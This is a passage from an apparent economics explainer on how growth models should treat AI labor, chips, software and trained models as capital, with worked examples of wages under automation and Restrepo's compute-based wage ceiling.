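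More AI labor always adds to owners' savings in this model, but its effect on wages depends on how easily it replaces people. If capital earns 30% of output, more AI labor lowers total wages when the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor is above about 3.3 (1 divided by 0.3), and raises them when it is lower. Erdil and Besiroglu add AI workers directly to human workers, which makes the elasticity infinite. With other capital held fixed, more AI labor can therefore only lower wages in their model.

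Edhan and Hellman also find that automating more tasks can lower output and still bring breakaway closer, by moving income from workers to the owners of AI. Output falls when AI labor is scarcer than the effective human labor it displaces. In Korinek and Suh's model, firms would keep people on those tasks, so automation never reduces output. That assumption seems more natural if firms can choose whether to automate.

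### When chips are scarce

Treating all capital as a single stock implies that a warehouse can start doing the work of a data centre as soon as AI learns a new task. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in an extension of their model, where capital for one task can't move to another and AI chips have to accumulate separately.

For example, suppose an economy has 100 workers and 500 units of machinery and buildings, which already do half of all tasks. AI suddenly becomes able to do another quarter of the tasks, but only with chips, and nobody has built any yet. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, Korinek and Suh's equations give these results as investors add chips:

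| Chips, in worker-equivalents | Output | Wage | Earnings per unit of chips | Earnings per unit of other capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 571 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 649 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| 250 | 727 | 3.3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Until there are 100 worker-equivalents of chips, some people still do the newly automated tasks. A chip earns as much as a person, and more chips lower the earnings of both. Beyond 100, everyone has moved to tasks that AI can't do. Wages recover, and the return on chips drops. At 250, chips earn no more than other capital, so investors start adding to both.

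With a single capital stock, the existing 500 units would spread over the new tasks as soon as AI learned them, and output would jump from 333 to 571 before anyone had built a chip. The two versions give the same output only once the economy has chips equivalent to 250 workers. Korinek and Suh conclude that the high return on compute is temporary and that compute eventually becomes another form of capital, though they acknowledge that the adjustment may take a long time.

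The length of the adjustment depends on how readily manufacturers can supply more chips. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) assumes that the price of compute rises with how much the economy uses. If a 1% higher price increases supply by 1%, doubling compute use doubles the price and quadruples total spending. If a 1% higher price increases supply by 4%, doubling use raises the price by only 19%. The price in this model stays high as long as demand does, whereas GATE's adjustment cost falls when expansion slows.

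The recent rise in GPU rents looks more like the result of a temporary shortage than a permanent increase. SemiAnalysis partly attributes the rise in H100 rents in early 2026 to demand for Anthropic's models, as the company's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. But by late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A few months of falling rents don't show that manufacturers could meet the far larger demand that would come from AI able to do most jobs.

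### Software and trained models

Better software raises the output of existing chips. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this effect by multiplying compute by a stock of reusable knowledge. If $5 billion of research doubles software efficiency, the $100 billion of chips in the example support 6.4 million workers under the brain anchor instead of 3.2 million. A model that added the research spending to the chip stock dollar for dollar would give $105 billion of capital and only about 3.4 million workers.

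*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a commentary on work by the economist Pascual Restrepo, cites an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

Growth models can include gains from better software by letting the productivity of capital rise over time, which is enough if software improves on a fixed schedule. But if investors choose between buying chips and funding research, or if AI workers do some of the research, the model needs to treat software as a separate stock with its own investment.

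Training raises a different problem, because one training run serves many AI workers. At a tradeoff slope of *m* = 1, doubling all compute quadruples output, but most growth models assume that doubling every input only doubles output. Under the growth models' assumption, competitive markets can pay each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output, and the payments add up exactly to total output.

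With shared training, paying each input its marginal product would take more than the total value of output. Suppose AI produces $100 billion of output and *m* is 1. A 1% increase in runtime compute adds 1% to output, so runtime compute would receive the whole $100 billion. Training compute would also receive $100 billion by the same rule, bringing total payments to twice the value of output. Developers can recover their training costs only by charging more than it costs to run the AI, and an economic model with perfect competition leaves out that margin.

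Constant returns may still be a reasonable simplification over a long period. Epoch AI acknowledges that the extra returns eventually run out, and Thompson and colleagues note that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could cause decreasing returns. But for a single large expansion of compute, assuming constant returns probably understates the gain in output.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats trained models as a separate stock. Part of their depreciation rate is fixed, and part depends on how fast the technological frontier advances. This helps predict a developer's profits, because a rival's better model can make an expensive training run almost worthless within months. This depreciation matters less for the number of AI workers, since the same chips can usually run the better model.

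### Idle time and uneven ability

Unused compute time can't be saved for later, but the same is true of time on a truck or in a hotel room, so this doesn't set AI labor apart from ordinary capital. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some developers committed to more servers than they could use. Chips may be easier to keep in use than trucks or hotel rooms, because a customer on another continent can rent them.

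A modeller still has to allow for idle hours, because unused compute can't be saved for later. An H100 that costs $1.60 an hour to own and run costs $3.20 per useful hour if peak demand is twice the average and the owner has no other work for it. If the owner fills three quarters of the idle time with work that can wait, such as research whose results can be used later, the cost falls to about $1.83.

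AI's uneven ability is harder to represent with a single capital stock. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) assumes that traditional capital complements cognitive workers more than manual ones, and that AI does the opposite. More traditional capital then raises cognitive wages relative to manual wages, while more AI lowers them. A model that combines AI and traditional capital into one stock can't produce both effects.

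Dividing work into separate tasks or occupations solves part of this problem without adding a second capital stock. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one kind of capital but lets AI automate only cognitive work. In its most extreme scenario, average wages in 2030 are 9.7% higher than they would be without AI, with cognitive wages 11.5% lower and wages in other occupations 33.6% higher.

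### How the cost of compute limits wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens to wages if compute can reproduce all human work. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute will grow without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all work doubles output. For each kind of work, AI labor is compute divided by R, as in GATE.

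A small economy with 100 people shows how the limit on wages arises. Each unit of output requires one unit of bookkeeping and one unit of repair work, and a person can produce one unit of either in a year. Without AI, 50 people do each job, so the economy makes 50 units of output a year and each person earns 0.5 units.

AI needs 2 units of compute for a unit of bookkeeping and 8 for a unit of repair work. Once compute is plentiful, making one more unit of output with AI alone takes 10 units of compute, so each unit of compute is worth 0.1 units of output. A person who does repair work saves 8 units of compute, worth 0.8, while a bookkeeper saves 2, worth 0.2. Everyone therefore chooses repair work and earns 0.8, because employers would buy compute rather than pay more, and an employer who offered less could be outbid by another who would still profit.

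Total output is

0.1 × (compute + 8 × 100)

When compute grows from 200 to 9,200 units, the economy's output rises from 100 to 1,000 units, but people still earn 80. Their share of income falls from 80% to 8%, although nobody's wage drops. In Restrepo's general formula, a person's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to reproduce the most compute-intensive work that person can do.

People who can't change jobs may do much worse. If half of the 100 people can only keep books and the other half can only do repairs, the bookkeepers' wage falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a 60% loss, while the repairers' wage rises to 0.8. Total wages are still 50, the same as before AI.

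Better software doesn't necessarily lower these wages. If AI needs half as much compute for both jobs, each unit of compute becomes worth twice as much, and repair workers still earn 0.8. If the requirement falls only for repair work, from 8 to 2, their wage drops to 0.5. The limit therefore depends on how good AI is at people's best work relative to everything else.

The brain anchor gives a rough dollar figure for the limit on wages. If AI could do every cognitive task on one H100, rented at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, nobody could charge much more than that for cognitive work, except to the extent that hiring a person saved the employer review and integration costs. But at that price employers would want far more chips than exist, so rents would rise, and the limit on wages would rise with them until manufacturers caught up with demand.

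Restrepo also distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because the compute is worth more elsewhere. Even then, wages for that work can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to do it, because employers would automate it if people charged more.

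Restrepo argues that labor's share of income eventually falls to zero. The argument compares the computing power of human brains with a possible long-run limit of 1e54 FLOP/s, which gives little indication of when this might happen. Under the brain anchor, the chip stock at the end of 2025 would have to grow about 2,000-fold before Restrepo's upper limit on labor's share fell below 10%. This would take just over eight years at 2.5-fold annual growth, or about four if software efficiency also tripled every year on all tasks.

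This model takes the growth of compute as given and leaves out how it is funded. In an extension where AI also does science, output grows faster than compute because some of the compute improves technology. If compute grows by 10% a year, output grows by about 13.5% at the research productivity that Korinek and colleagues assume. But faster output growth doesn't speed up compute growth, so the model omits the main feedback in GATE and the Full Takeoff Model.

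### Economists' replies

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI if labor and compute are the only scarce inputs. A representative group of workers could withdraw from the AI economy and produce as people did before. If they would earn more that way, the AI economy isn't using their labor efficiently.

Thompson and colleagues are much less confident. The withdrawal argument compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's workers already use machines for many tasks and might lose from further automation. Korinek and Suh's model supports this objection, because when wages collapse they fall back to A, the wage people would earn with no automation. Workers can therefore lose most of what they earn today without contradicting Restrepo's result. The argument is also weaker if workers need land or energy that the AI economy is using.

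Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing. They report that annual performance gains for ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have not slowed in the same way so far, and their performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year.

Even where AI can do the work, people may remain cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer-vision tasks in which employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving would cut the cost about a million-fold, so this can only apply to tasks where automation now costs vastly more than the labor it would save.

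Some coverage has made Restrepo's conclusion sound more reassuring than it is. Restrepo raises only as a possibility that AI won't automate most human work because the work isn't important enough, but Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction. Even in that case, wages for the remaining work would have a ceiling. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that people keep working because AI has more valuable work to do. ITIF's *Getting Korea's Narrative Right* (2025) objects to commentary that used the model to justify publicly owned compute. Restrepo mentions publicly owned compute and a universal income as options, but the model doesn't show that either is the right policy.

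### Choosing between one stock and several

A single capital stock is adequate for estimating long-run growth after chip supply has caught up with demand. Korinek and Suh show that it also works when automation is slow and steady, because investors can build the chips for each new task as AI becomes able to do it. In many takeoff scenarios, chips are still scarce and automation is fast or uneven. The table gives the main reasons to separate the stocks and a way to check whether a model needs separate stocks.

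| What the modeller wants to study | Stock to separate | Result that reveals a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump in what AI can do | Chips | Output jumps before anyone installs new chips |
| Choosing between research and buying chips | Software | Doubling software efficiency adds no workers until the next chip purchase |
| How capable AI becomes, or competition between developers | Trained models | Stopping all training doesn't slow the automation of new tasks |

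The last two checks are easy to run. A modeller can set chip purchases to zero for a year, double software efficiency, and see whether the number of AI workers doubles. Setting training to zero should leave existing AI workers in place but delay or prevent the automation of new tasks, unless better software or extra runtime compute makes up for the missing training.

Different depreciation rates can also justify separate stocks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) tracks ordinary and AI capital separately and calculates how extra AI capital affects the growth of the total. Suppose an extra dollar of AI capital produces 40 cents a year, people save 12 of those cents, and the total stock is growing by 3% a year. If AI capital depreciates by 5% a year, replacing wear and keeping up with growth takes 8 cents, so the extra dollar raises the growth rate. At 30% depreciation it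 takes 33 cents, so the extra dollar lowers the growth rate. A model with one average rate, dominated by ordinary capital, would not show this reversal. But if about 5% of chips fail each year, their physical depreciation is close to GATE's 6.5% for ordinary capital, which makes depreciation alone a weaker reason to separate the stocks than the rapid fall in the price of computing.

Wages are usually a more sensitive check than output. Korinek and colleagues vary how much the capital stock grows when its rental price rises. In their extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 21% higher than without AI if a 1% rise in the rental price increases the capital stock by only 1%, and 43% higher if capital is available without limit at a constant price. Across these assumptions, the average wage ranges from 9% lower to 30% higher. A model that gets the supply of capital wrong can therefore give a plausible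 figure for GDP but predict that wages will rise when they would fall.

A model with a single capital stock can represent a chip shortage simply by making all capital harder to expand, but this makes office buildings as scarce as chips. To see whether this matters, a modeller can compare the returns on chips and other capital per dollar invested, after allowing for wear and falling prices. If chips have much higher returns for several years, the model needs a separate stock for chips, and it should show the difference in returns shrinking as manufacturers catch up with demand.
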